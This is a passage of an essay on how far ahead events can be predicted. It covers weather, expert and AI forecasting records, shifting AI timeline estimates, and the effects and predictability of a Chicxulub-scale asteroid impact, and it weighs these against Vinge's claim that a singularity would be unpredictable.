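The horizon here is five years. Beyond it, the forecaster does worse than the base rate, usually a sign of overconfidence. If the forecaster's error rose to 0.22 one year ahead and reached 0.25 at 18 months, the horizon would have shrunk from five years to one and a half. This would matter even though there had always been a horizon, because somebody planning a power station would have lost most of the forecasts they needed.

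Prediction horizons sometimes shrink this way. In February 2020, economists in the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's Survey of Professional Forecasters expected American unemployment to be about 3.6% in the second quarter, but it averaged 13%. In normal times, the survey's forecasts for the next quarter are rarely off by more than a few tenths of a point. The pandemic shortened the horizon for predicting unemployment to a few weeks, and the horizon lengthened again afterwards.

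The formula can also mislead after a great change in the world, so skill then has to be read together with the size of the errors. If an event happens in 30% of years, forecasting the base rate of 30% every year gives an average error of 0.21. If conditions change and the event now happens in 90% of years, the same forecast has an average error of 0.45. Another forecaster with an error of 0.30 would then have a skill of 0.33, which looks respectable, but answering 50% every time would do better than either forecast.

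Szabo's comparison with the stock market fails here. Hardly anybody can beat the base rate when predicting whether American shares will rise next year, so the prediction horizon is close to zero. But the base rate is itself informative, since shares have risen in roughly three years out of four since 1926, and pension funds rely on it when they plan. A singularity could take away the base rates as well as the skill, because nobody has a record of how often anything happens in a world that machines run. People would then be in a worse position than investors are, and that part of the claim is new.

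### Two weeks of weather

Weather has the best-understood prediction horizon. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow as the forecast runs forward. Suppose the error starts at 1/64 of the error from simply forecasting the seasonal average, and doubles every two days. After six doublings, or 12 days, the forecast is no better than the average. Measuring the atmosphere twice as precisely allows one more doubling, which extends the useful forecast by only two days.

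In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better instruments cannot extend the horizon forever, because errors about small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors about large storms. Each further gain in precision concerns smaller features, so it adds less time than the one before rather than another two days. If the gains were two days, then one, then half a day, and so on, they would never total more than four days. Lorenz estimated a limit of about two weeks, and later work with much better models gives a similar figure.

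Within that limit, Tyler is right about weather. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) found that forecasts had been improving by about a day per decade, so that a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. AI is making the weather more predictable still. In December 2024 Google DeepMind published GenCast, a model trained on past weather, which beat the leading conventional system on 97% of 1,320 measures over forecasts of up to 15 days.

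Much also remains predictable beyond the two-week limit. A meteorologist cannot say whether it will rain in Oslo on 20 January 2031, but knows that it will almost certainly be colder there that day than in July.

### Forecasts of politics and technology

Human affairs have no such clear limit, partly because people, unlike the weather, react to forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of political and economic forecasts from 284 experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy declined toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

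Slow-moving subjects can be predicted further ahead. In a study published in 2023, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where the specialists had no advantage.

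Technology forecasts have been similarly uneven. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Albright thought steady trends in the underlying hardware had made computing and communications easier to forecast.

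The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on the same trends in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which made predictions for 2009. For *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh split the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, counting anything that had come true by 2011. The volunteers found 42% of their sample true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Reviews commissioned by Kurzweil scored him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

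Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive because many of the statements were specific. But it is hard to judge Kurzweil's skill from that figure, since nobody knows what share of the statements a sensible person without his theory would have got right. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model, which continues exponential trends in computing, deserves more attention than his personal judgement. They think experts are often better at building models than at making predictions themselves.

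### What experts expected of AI

People have predicted the arrival of human-level AI for as long as the field has existed. Armstrong and colleagues found that the predicted dates did not converge over time, and that experts' dates looked no different from non-experts'. Credentials did not help to identify the better forecasts either. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, would have seemed the most reliable judges available, but they were far too optimistic. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no standing in the field, correctly described in 1965 why their methods would struggle, for example with ambiguous language. But he went too far in suggesting that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do.

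*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the results of several polls. In one from the early 1970s, 17% of 67 computer scientists said machines would match an adult human in 20 years, or about 1992. At a conference in 2006, 41% of 123 respondents said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. In their own poll in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers from 170 respondents were a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040.

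The change between 2006 and 2013 partly reflects whom the organisers asked and how they asked them. Two of the four groups in the later poll had attended conferences organised by one or both of the pollsters, and one of those conferences was specifically for people working on general AI. Most of these forecasts cannot be scored yet, but the experts disagreed by half a century or more, so most of them must be far wrong whatever happens.

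Shorter forecasts can be scored, and 38 questions from a large tournament held in 2022 now have answers. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others superforecasters, meaning people with unusually good records in earlier contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what then happened in AI:

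| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Result on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50% to everything. But the four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2022 would probably have missed all of them.

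They also do not show that AI is harder to predict than other technology. The same people forecast how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. This time both groups overestimated progress, by factors of 32 and 60, in a technology that involves no feedback from intelligence. That is good evidence for Szabo's side of the argument.

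Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than members of the public. But individual participants did not beat a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. By the formula above, with either rule as the base rate, they showed no skill at forecasting two or three years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts greatly improved accuracy. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

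### Trend lines and moving dates

Plain trends have also worked fairly well for AI on one broad measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. At the old rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months. A trend line drawn in 2024 would therefore have been too low, but it would have given a good idea of the general level that AI would reach two years later.

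The index is much less informative about particular uses. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had roughly the same index score, but when Epoch AI graded both models by hand on tasks from its own work, Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82% (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). A correct forecast of both index scores would have given no reason to expect that gap. This is what we would expect if the weak claim were true, although detailed forecasts were less reliable than general ones before AI too.

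Dates are harder to forecast than levels, as the record of the AI Futures Project shows. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later left OpenAI and founded the group, wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged in April 2025 that he had got nearly all of it right so far. His misses included the date of US restrictions on chip exports to China, which came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and a wave of AI propaganda that did not come. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, was by then a volunteer on Kokotajlo's project. People also noticed this forecast because it had come true, unlike many others from 2021.

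Since then, the group's dates have moved in both directions:

- In April 2025 it published the scenario *AI 2027*, which had AI automating its own development in 2027. Kokotajlo later said that the authors' actual expectations had been somewhat later than that.
- In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave the new date for superintelligence as 2034.
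- In early 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming.
- In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its dates only slightly but said that it felt somewhat more confident.
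- In November 2026 all of the update's authors said that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The main reason for the last change was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the update in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) and reports that Kokotajlo had given the recent acceleration only about a 4% chance. Eli Lifland, another member of the group, moved his median forecast for the AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

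A skilled forecaster can change a date often, because important new information should change a forecast. A forecaster who already knows that next month's date will be earlier should move it now, so honest forecasts of an uncertain date should change unpredictably in both directions, as these did. But the changes should not be much larger than the forecaster's stated uncertainty allows. A group that felt more confident in the summer and then made its largest change in the autumn had probably been overconfident.

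Mowshowitz thinks the group moved its dates in the right direction, but he is less confident about 2027. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in that year below 50%, though not far below, and thinks people could have drawn much of the same conclusion months earlier from what the companies were already saying. He explains that such dates move so much because a small change in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when something happens. For example, a milestone 28 points away on an index that rises 14 points a year is two years off. If progress doubles in speed, it is one year off, and METR's range of a 1.3 to 3 times speedup would put it eight to eighteen months away.

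Nobody has shown that AI progress can now be predicted less far ahead than before. People with good forecasting records predicted it badly in 2022, when AI contributed much less to its own development, and trend lines have predicted it fairly well since. METR's estimate gives a reason to expect the trend lines to become less reliable. By the end of 2027 it will be clear whether the group's latest forecast was better than the one it replaced.

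### When machines make the forecasts

Alexander Chislenko, a writer on technology who commented on Vinge in 1998, preferred the phrase "concept horizon" to "singularity" because it refers to an observer. One forecaster may see what another cannot. If machines become better forecasters than people, people's own horizon could shrink while that of the machines they consult moves further out.

AI systems have recently caught up with people at forecasting. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest that no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The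 gap was about as small in the spring of 2026, but a year earlier it was 20 points.

A tie means only that the machines' horizon is about as long as the professionals'. The questions also covered only a few months. But people can use a machine's forecasts without understanding how it makes them. They can take a thousand events to which it gave an 80% chance and check whether about 800 of them happened. If it passes such tests, people could use it to foresee things they could never have worked out themselves, which would make the strong claim even harder to defend.

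Machines would not be able to predict everything either. Popper meant his formal proof of the step about knowledge to show that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. A machine that worked out today everything it would discover next year would already have done next year's work. The proof does not rule out a machine predicting people or a weaker machine. But if machines make most of the discoveries, they will be as unable to predict their own future knowledge as people have always been to predict theirs. Vinge's argument also applies to machines, since each generation would be unable to predict every choice of a smarter successor.

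Good forecasters can also make a subject harder to forecast. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1965 that if traders already use all the information they have, prices will move only when something unexpected happens. When machines find a pattern in share prices, they trade on it until it disappears. AI may therefore make Szabo's stock market less predictable while making the weather more predictable. Many contests between companies, armies or political parties resemble the market more than the weather, because each side wants to surprise the others.

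It would still be hard to decide which machine to believe about the distant future. A record of a thousand three-month forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy over 30 years, and a proper record of 30-year forecasts would take 30 years to collect. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for a shortcut by testing whether the participants who were most accurate in the short run shared a view about the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. If the same is true of machines, two with equally good records could give opposite answers about the world after a singularity, and people couldn't use their scores to choose between them.

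## What would a Chicxulub-scale impact do, and how much of it can be predicted?

Critics who compare a singularity with an asteroid impact have in mind an impact on the scale of Chicxulub. Astronomers could forecast the path of such an asteroid as well as they can that of a much smaller one, about 60 metres wide, which will pass some 22,900 km from the centre of the Moon shortly before 3 pm Greenwich time on 22 December 2032. Forecasts of the impact's effects get worse as they move from rock and dust to living things and then to human societies, where nobody can forecast even share prices that precisely a week ahead.

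### The first day

Most of the damage comes from speed. Take a rocky sphere 10 km wide, with a density of 3,000 kg/m³, moving at 20 km/s. Its volume is about 5.2 × 10¹¹ m³ and its mass m is about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ kg, so its energy is

½mv² ≈ 3 × 10²³ joules.

A megaton of TNT releases about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, so the sphere carries about 75 million megatons of energy. The largest bomb ever exploded released about 50 megatons. The real asteroid may have been bigger than this sphere. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* (Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues, 2025) gives its width as 10–15 km, and a body 15 km wide would carry more than three times as much energy as the sphere at the same speed.

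At 20 km/s, the asteroid crossed the lowest 10 km of the atmosphere in half a second and left a crater about 200 km wide. According to the 2022 review *The Chicxulub impact and its environmental consequences*, the collision threw out several thousand gigatonnes of rock (a gigatonne is a billion tonnes) at more than 5 km/s. Dust, soot and sulphate spread around the Earth within hours. Debris falling back through the upper air made it glow with heat, but researchers disagree about whether this set forests alight far from the crater. Tamara Goldin and Jay Melosh calculated in 2009 that the falling particles would have shielded the ground from much of the heat.

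ScienceAlert reports that the impact caused a tsunami 1.5 km high. Seismic waves travelled up rivers and caused landslides, which buried fish so well that their ear bones still show they died in the northern spring. But *A Post Impact Deep Freeze for Dinosaurs*, in Eos, points out that these effects were too brief and local to change life across the whole planet.

### Darkness and cold

Three materials blocked the sunlight: dust from pulverised rock, soot, and sulphate droplets that formed from sulphur in the rocks at the impact site. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much each contributed. Rodiouchkina and colleagues list results from climate models by teams under Elisabetta Pierazzo, Julia Brugger, Clay Tabor and Cem Berk Senel. The table adds a newer result from *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns* (Ying, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026).

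| Model | Material in the air | Cooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pierazzo, 2003 | Sulphur | 2–8 °C |
| Brugger, 2017 | Sulphur | 27–30 °C, coldest after 3 years |
| Tabor, 2020 | Sulphur, soot and dust | 14 °C in the first 4 years |
| Senel, 2023 | Sulphur, soot and dust | 24 °C in the first 18 months |
| Ying and colleagues, 2026 | Sulphur, soot and dust | 14 °C at the sea surface within 3 years |

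The last figure is not directly comparable with the others, because the sea cools less than the land. Even so, the estimates range from a severe ice age to something much worse. The 2003 and 2017 teams used the same estimate of the amount of sulphur, so most of the difference between their results must come from how their models represent the climate.

The darkness may have mattered more than the cold. Senel, Kaskes and colleagues measured the grains in a North Dakota deposit and found more fine dust than earlier researchers had assumed (*Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust*, 2023). In their simulations, the dust stayed up for 15 years, cooled the surface by as much as 15 °C and stopped photosynthesis for about 620 days. Senel says in Discover's *Did a Dust Plume Kill the Dinosaurs* that sulphur or soot alone would have stopped photosynthesis for less than six months,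 and not everywhere. Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues instead think that soot from oil-rich rock at the impact site caused severe cold away from the tropics, and drought with milder cooling nearer the equator (*Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, 2016).

Rodiouchkina and colleagues tried to measure the sulphur directly. The rocks at the impact site contain an unusually high proportion of a heavy form of sulphur, so the team could estimate how much of the sulphur in a layer of ancient sediment had fallen from the sky. They multiplied the amount per unit area by the Earth's surface area and got 67 gigatonnes, give or take 39. The most trusted earlier estimate, from a simulation of the collision, was 325 gigatonnes. All five of their sites were in North America, so the result depends on the sulphur having fallen evenly around the world.

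A study that cut the estimate of sulphur released by the impact from 325 to 67 gigatonnes concluded that the winter was probably milder than recent models imply. However, in a 2003 model, cooling hardly increased once the air held more than about 30 gigatonnes of sulphur. If that is right, the smaller amount of sulphur may have shortened the winter more than it reduced the cooling.

### What killed three-quarters of species

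The impact probably wiped out about 75% of species, including all the dinosaurs except birds. To find out how, Ying and colleagues simulated an ocean containing plankton of different sizes and ways of feeding, then dimmed the light for the first years after the impact. In the model, the total growth of marine plants and algae fell by 99.5%, and 78% of the plankton types died out. The survivors were all no more than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across.

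The team then tested darkness and cooling separately. When they reduced only the light, most of the same types died out. When they cooled only the sea, nearly all survived except in the far north and south. Larger creatures need more energy, and the darkness had cut off their supply.

The simulation uses sunlight estimates from Senel's team, who assumed 325 gigatonnes of sulphur. A lower figure would change the temperatures, but it should affect the extinctions less if dust caused most of the darkness. In Ying and colleagues' model, a type of plankton died out once its remaining mass fell below that of a single individual, so larger types had a higher threshold. They got the right pattern only with this rule, not with the same threshold for every type. That makes their explanation plausible, but they already knew from fossils which plankton had died, and forecasting an extinction would be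 harder.

### Six months of grain

An impact much smaller than Chicxulub would still damage farming everywhere. *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* simulates the dust from asteroids about 500–700 m wide. In the worst case, 0.4 gigatonnes of dust cools the world by up to 4 °C and reduces plant growth on land by 36%. Chicxulub may have produced 2,000 gigatonnes of pulverised rock.

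After an impact on that scale, people would have to live on stored food. A person eating only grain needs about 0.6 kg a day, so 8.2 billion people would eat 1.8 billion tonnes a year. At the end of a season the world has roughly 900 million tonnes of grain in store. That would last six months if governments shared it equally and nobody fed any to animals. But photosynthesis might stop for 20 months, and the cold would last much longer. In the simulation by Ying and colleagues, the sea took about 30 years to return to its old temperature.

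Some researchers have looked for foods that need no sunlight. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce proposed growing mushrooms on dead trees, turning wood into sugar with enzymes, and farming bacteria that live on natural gas. They argued that such foods could keep everybody alive if people cooperated. The difficulty is producing them fast enough, because the grain would run out after six months. Juan García Martínez and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, even with builders working around the clock, factories growing bacteria on hydrogen could supply only 3–10% of the protein people need by the end of the first year.

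Those plans also need electricity, steel, skilled workers and trade between countries. In 2007 and 2008, when world rice harvests were good, India and Vietnam restricted exports to protect their own people, and the price of rice roughly tripled within months. After the eruption of Tambora in 1815, the world cooled by less than 1 °C, and hungry crowds rioted in Britain and France. A government that expected darkness for a year and a half would have a much stronger reason to keep its food, and would also have to decide which of its own people to feed. The same 900 million tonnes could keep a tenth of the world's population alive for five years if the other nine-tenths received none of it.

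A Chicxulub-scale impact would probably kill most people, and few states would be likely to survive in their present form. Human extinction is much less certain. On land, hardly any animal heavier than about 25 kg survived Chicxulub, but people, unlike those animals, can store food and burn coal for warmth. Ten thousand people would need about 11,000 tonnes of grain to last five years, less than the cargo of one ordinary grain ship. They would then have to farm in a cold climate with whatever seeds and tools they had left. Nobody has a record of comparable cases from which to estimate their chances.

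The planet itself would probably recover. *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth* simulated a Chicxulub-scale impact in several climates. The whole Earth froze over in the climate of the last ice age, but not in the preindustrial climate, which was cooler than today's.

### How the odds for asteroid 2024 YR4 rose and fell

People might know about an impact years in advance. A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and automatic systems soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. By the end of January the estimated chance was above 1%. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that it peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, then fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% after another night's observations, and 0.004% within the week.

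The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this as the usual pattern. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 1.2 million km long, with every point equally likely. The Earth, about 12,700 km wide, takes up roughly 1% of the line, so the chance of an impact is 1%. New observations then rule out half the line. The chance doubles to 2% if the Earth is in the remaining half and drops to zero if it isn't. Both results are equally likely, so the average of the new odds is still 1%. Astronomers may see the odds rise several times in a row, but they have no reason to raise them in advance.

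Observers had limited time to track asteroid 2024 YR4 because it was fading. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that moonlight stopped all observations for about a week in February. By the time they resumed, only large telescopes could detect the asteroid. Observers had also searched old images and found a faint streak from two days before the discovery, which helped to fix the orbit.

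That left the Moon, with odds that rose to about 4%. A hit there would have released about 6.5 megatons, according to *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), less than a ten-millionth of the energy of Chicxulub. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again, too faint for any telescope on the ground. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give its expected position in 2032 along a line measured from the Earth:

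| | Expected position (km) | Standard error (km) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new observations | −269,000 | 23,000 |
| After | −280,610 | 720 |

The asteroid would hit the Moon only if it crossed between −260,500 and −257,870. A bell curve with the earlier values gives that range a probability of about 4%. With the new values, the nearer end of the range is 28 standard errors from the best estimate, so the asteroid will miss. The best estimate had moved by only half of the original standard error, which suggests that the astronomers had judged their uncertainty well. De Wit and colleagues also rule out any impact on the Earth for the next 100 years.

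Even an asteroid's orbit can be predicted only so far ahead. Sunlight warms the asteroid, which then gives off heat that pushes it very slightly. For 2024 YR4, this adds only 5% to the uncertainty in the forecast for 2032. But each close pass by a planet magnifies small errors, so forecasts for an asteroid that makes many such passes eventually become useless.

### How often, and from where?

Bodies about 10 km wide hit the Earth roughly once every 100 million years. If the impacts come at random, the chance in any particular century is about one in a million.

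Astronomers can improve on that base rate by searching for asteroids and tracking their orbits. In 2011 a team using NASA's WISE space telescope estimated that surveys had found 911 of about 981 near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km, and all of those 10 km or wider. None of the known asteroids 10 km or wider is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. By December 2025 NASA was tracking more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, according to Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* (2026). Most of the undiscovered ones are small. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, a telescope built to find them, no earlier than September 2027.

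Another Chicxulub-scale impact in the next hundred years would therefore probably have to involve a comet from the outer solar system, and people might get little warning. Astronomers discovered comet Siding Spring in January 2013, and 21 months later it passed Mars at about a third of the distance between the Earth and the Moon. People would try to deflect a dangerous comet. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 m wide, and measurably changed its orbit around a larger asteroid. A body 10 km wide would have over 200,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so two years would be very short notice.

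### After the dust settles

Where the asteroid hit may have mattered a great deal. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, by Kaiho and Oshima, estimated that the same asteroid would have had only about a 13% chance of causing a mass extinction at a random spot, because few places have enough oil-rich rock to produce the soot. If dust did most of the damage, as Senel's team found, the site would matter less.

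For a real asteroid, though, astronomers could predict the impact site rather than treat it as random. In October 2008 they found a small asteroid about 19 hours before it arrived and correctly predicted that it would come down over northern Sudan. With years of warning, geologists could study the rocks at the expected site and estimate how much soot and sulphur the impact would release.

Biologists could also partly predict which species would survive. According to Ying and colleagues, species are more likely to survive if they are small, tolerate low light, can lie dormant or can live on several kinds of food. A biologist in the age of the dinosaurs who knew this could have predicted that small mammals were more likely to survive than large dinosaurs. But the biologist could not have predicted whales, bats and people by studying a shrew-sized insect-eater.

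Even with fossil evidence, researchers struggle to explain parts of the recovery. In Ying and colleagues' simulation, plankton bloomed again soon after the light returned, but with far fewer types. *Rapid ocean acidification and protracted Earth system recovery* (2019) tries to explain why diversity and the ocean's carbon cycle took so long to recover, and argues that the collapse of ocean life itself had lasting effects.

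The effects on human societies would be harder still to predict. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people around 1350 and left landowners everywhere short of workers. Serfdom died out in England over the next two centuries, but landowners in Poland and Prussia tied peasants to the land more tightly than before. Even with hindsight, historians still argue about why. Someone planning for an impact could predict hunger and a shortage of workers with confidence, and could sensibly store food and seeds in many countries. But nobody could predict which of those countries would still exist 50 years later, or whether the people living there would be free.

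## Does the asteroid comparison refute the claim about prediction?

After an impact like Chicxulub, nobody could say which countries would still exist in 50 years, yet people seldom describe an asteroid as a limit to prediction. They often describe the singularity as one. This suggests an objection:

1. People call the singularity a limit to prediction because it would change history so much that what they know now would no longer apply.
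2. Another impact like Chicxulub would change human history even more.
3. Nobody calls an asteroid impact a limit to prediction.
4. So a change does not become a limit to prediction just by being very large, and the singularity is not such a limit.

If people are right to treat an impact as an ordinary catastrophe, the first half of the conclusion follows, but the second half follows only if the size of the change was the only reason for the claim about the singularity.

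Some people do argue that the singularity would be unpredictable because the change would be so large. The Long Now Foundation's summary of Vinge's talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007) describes "so profound a transformation that the other side of it is unknowable". But Vinge usually gave a different reason. In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview, he said that many apocalyptic visions were in circulation but that his own was "very narrow". In the passage, which Elon University reprints, he says that machines as smart as people would soon lead to smarter ones and that he chose the word "singularity" because things would be unknowable beyond that point, but he does not mention how much would be destroyed.

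*Why the Technological Singularity Won't Happen* makes a similar objection using conquests instead of an asteroid. It quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said in 2018 that for the first time in history we have no idea what society will be like in a couple of decades. People who lived through the rise of Islam in the seventh century or the Mongol invasions in the thirteenth would presumably have disagreed. This comparison is better in one respect, because it answers Harari's claim about ignorance with examples of ignorance, whereas the asteroid objection answers a claim about ignorance with an example of destruction.

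### Which would change more?

Step 2 is hard to check because disruption has no agreed unit of measurement. Vinge's 1993 paper, reprinted in an anthology as *Technological Singularity* (2013), opens by comparing the coming change with the rise of human life on Earth. *A World of Views* (2014) goes further, calling it perhaps the most significant evolutionary transition in human history, and probably in the history of life on the planet. Eric Chaisson, in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), thinks it unlikely to be any more fundamental than many earlier developments, but like the other two works, his doesn't explain how to measure significance.

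Theodore Modis, the critic of exponential forecasts, did try to measure it. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he lists 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet, which he had compiled from 13 sources some twenty years earlier. Number 9 combines the asteroid collision, the mass extinction and the first primates. Modis dates it to 55 million years ago, about 11 million years too late for the impact, because each date is an average over a cluster of events. He assumes that a milestone's importance I equals the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone, ΔT, so that

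added complexity = I / ΔT.

He also assumes that all milestones are about equally important. The next milestone after the asteroid came 26.5 million years later. The next one after the cluster that includes nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA came 45 years later. By this formula, the mid-twentieth century added about 590,000 times as much complexity as the asteroid did.

That ratio doesn't measure which event was more disruptive, because Modis assumed from the start that they were equally important. The list shows that a catastrophe can appear alongside inventions in a history of accelerating change without breaking the trend. Ray Kurzweil used the same milestones to argue that a singularity is near, but Modis drew the opposite conclusion. An exponential curve through them implied five more milestones between 2009 and 2021, and he saw none. He prefers an S-shaped curve,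 which puts the next two milestones in about 2033 and 2078, and he suggests that advances in AI and robotics might be part of the 2033 one.

Step 2 is true only of milder singularities. An impact that killed most people would disrupt human life more than a singularity that left everyone alive and prosperous, but a singularity that killed everyone would be at least as disruptive as any asteroid. Even where step 2 is true, it doesn't refute Vinge's argument, because the smaller of two changes can be harder to predict.

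### Great changes that people can foresee

Disruption and predictability can occur in any combination:

| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Changes human life greatly** | The Sun grows hotter until nothing can live on the Earth | Arab armies conquer the Persian empire in the seventh century |
| **Changes human life little** | A solar eclipse | Next week's lottery numbers |

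The asteroid objection is right that an event can be hugely disruptive and still be predictable. The Sun should last about another 5.5 billion years, for example, but astronomers can already foresee that it will make the Earth uninhabitable long before then. The strong claim therefore cannot rest only on how enormous the singularity would be.

Destruction can even make a system simpler. When players exchange pieces in chess, the game usually becomes easier to analyse. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, but nobody has done this for the 32 pieces at the start. If someone added just one piece to a solved ending without explaining how it moved, the solution would be useless and nobody could say who was winning.

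Modis describes a similar effect with a cup of coffee. The cup is easy to describe before anyone stirs in the cream, when the cream lies on top, and after thorough stirring, when it is everywhere. The swirls in between are the hardest to describe. A planet without life would be as easy to describe as the stirred cup, at least for someone interested in human affairs.

Still, large changes are more likely than small ones to remove the conditions a forecast depends on. Someone who hears only that an event will transform the world has some reason to trust old forecasts less. How much less depends on which of those conditions will change.

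### Does it deserve a special name?

A milder version of the objection is that the singularity is one great change among many and needs no name of its own. Tyler points out that historians speak of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and he thinks they are unlikely ever to call this change a singularity. He sees no serious scientific case for the word. Vinge conceded in 1998 that the word's greatest weakness was its suggestion that something becomes infinite, and he liked another commentator's alternative, "the transcendence". In an email that September, he also complained that discussions of his idea tended to spread to other kinds of great change that people might call a singularity.

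If "singularity" meant only a very great change, an asteroid impact would be one too. Thorstad's definition excludes asteroid impacts because it requires artificial agents. But a definition only determines what we call an event. If everyone agreed to call this one an "intelligence revolution" instead, they would still disagree about whether anyone could predict what came after it.

### A nuclear war in the plot

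The strongest reply to the asteroid objection is a remark Vinge made in 1983, although he was not answering that objection. He said that science-fiction writers needed a nuclear war to keep the world intelligible a century ahead. A war removes cities, factories and computers from a world that readers understand, and the people who remain have familiar motives such as hunger and ambition. Superintelligence would add an actor that neither readers nor writers understand.

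The war in such a plot also stops the singularity from happening. In an interview with Reason, Vinge said that physical disasters, especially nuclear war between states, could prevent it. A novelist could have used an asteroid just as well. His remark is therefore mainly evidence that he expected any future without superintelligence to stay intelligible, whether or not it included a catastrophe.

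Vernor Vinge's notes for his 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, begin with the claim that events after a singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, which almost by definition makes long-term thinking impractical. Vinge then assumes that no singularity will occur and sketches tens of thousands of years of human history.

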